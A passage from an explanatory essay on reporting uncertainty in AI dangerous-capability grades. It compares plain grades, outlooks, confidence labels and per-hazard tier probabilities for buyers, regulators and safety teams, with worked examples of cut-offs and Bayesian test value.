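An outlook would depend on whether anyone plans more tests. There is a 40 percent chance that the grade of 3 is too low. If only a decisive new test could change the grade, the chance of a change is 40 percent multiplied by the chance that such a test takes place. S&P's one-in-three rule would then require a warning only if the test were at least 83 percent likely, since 40% × 83% is about one in three. Otherwise the public would see "3, stable".

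A confidence label would show the doubt directly. If "low confidence" means less than a 70 percent chance that the grade is right, this model would get "3, low confidence". A model with a 60 percent chance of tier 3 and a 40 percent chance of tier 2 would get the same label, although its grade can only be wrong in the reassuring direction. A label like the climate panel's would instead rate the quality of the evidence. Evaluators might reach the same 60, 30 and 10 percent after ten days of testing or after four months, but the ten-day figures are more likely to change.

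The fullest format gives the probability of each tier and a hazard profile. An evaluator could set the overall tier to the highest that the model reaches on any hazard.

| Hazard | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Cyberattacks | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful advice to users | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | **0%** | **60%** | **30%** | **10%** |

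All the doubt about tiers 4 and 5 comes from biology. Each format supports different decisions.

| Format | Buyer | Regulator | Safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Can follow a rule such as "nothing above 3" | Can enforce rules written in grades | Can apply the standard safeguards for tier 3 |
| 3, stable | Can plan a contract around the likely grade | Can schedule its next review | Gains little, since it knows which tests are due |
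| 3, low confidence | Can ask for more evidence before buying | Can order more testing, but not for a particular hazard | Learns that the evidence is weak, but not where |
| Probabilities and hazard profile | Can set its own limit, such as an 80% chance of tier 3 or lower | Can act on a small chance of tier 5 | Can decide which hazard to test or guard against first |

A regulator that acts at a 5 percent chance of tier 5 should act here, because the chance is 10 percent. By the cost rule for capability thresholds, this cut-off suits a regulator that considers a missed tier 5 model 19 times as bad as needless intervention. The first three formats don't give it enough information to decide. Even if it knew that the grade of 3 had a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance of tier 5 could be anything from 0 to 40 percent. The climate panel's vocabulary wouldn't help either, since "very unlikely"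 covers 0 to 10 percent.

The grader could flag any model with at least a 5 percent chance of being in tier 5. That would serve this regulator, but one with a 2 percent cut-off would need another flag. Regulators would also have to specify whether the cut-off applies to each hazard or to the model as a whole. A model with a 3.5 percent chance of being in tier 5 for each of three independent hazards would have about a 10 percent chance of being in tier 5 for at least one of them, so it would be flagged only if the 5 percent cut-off applied to the model as a whole.

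The safety team can use the probabilities to decide whether another test is worth running. Suppose a new biology test detects a tier 5 model with probability d and never wrongly flags a less dangerous one. If p is the chance of tier 5 beforehand, then after a clean result it is

p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + 1 − p]

With p at 10 percent, a clean result on a test that catches half of all tier 5 models lowers the chance only to 5.3 percent, still above the regulator's cut-off. A test that catches 80 percent would lower it to 2.2 percent. The team can tell before spending any money that the weaker test alone couldn't clear the model.

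### Would the extra symbols help?

Busy buyers may look at the 3 and ignore everything after it. The experiments give this worry some support, since readers barely noticed the width of a range. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, also note that readers often ignore the numerical key to a verbal scale. Regulators and insurers can use the probabilities, and buyers who skip them are usually no worse off than with the grade alone. However, a hurried manager could misread "low confidence" as "low safety". Putting the numbers on the same line as the grade seems better than the separate form that bond agencies use.

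Confidence labels can be as coarse as grades, and the V Score is an example of how much information a label can omit. A developer might also pay for just enough testing to cross the boundary from "low" to "medium". But even a two-level label would distinguish a thoroughly tested model from a barely tested one, which a letter grade can't do. Listing the reasons for each deduction, as GRADE does, would restore much of what the label leaves out.

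The most serious objection is that evaluators may be unable to judge tier probabilities well. An estimate of the chance that another team would get much better performance from the model is partly opinion, but writing it as "10 percent" may make it look like a measurement. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from misunderstanding how a system works, and that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each group member write down an estimate before any discussion.

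An AI grader could go further and publish those estimates. Suppose five evaluators put the chance of tier 5 at 2, 5, 10, 10 and 23 percent. The average is 10 percent, and a regulator that acts at 5 percent or above would also learn that four of the five estimates reach that cut-off. If the estimates ran from 0.1 to 40 percent, the regulator would have good reason to demand more tests before relying on the average.

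A track record would help readers judge a grader's probabilities, up to a point. If a grader gives each of 50 models a 10 percent chance of belonging in tier 5, about five should turn out to belong there. If the estimates were right and the cases independent, ten or more would belong there only about 2 percent of the time. But someone has to establish each model's true tier later, which is much easier for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

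Evaluators who leave out probabilities are still making a judgement, since even "cannot rule out" implies a cut-off. If they can't put a number on their doubt, they could borrow Moody's other measure and report which assumption would change the grade. For example, they could write "Tier 5 if two more weeks of elicitation doubled the biology score", which requires no probability and gives the regulator a specific test to order.
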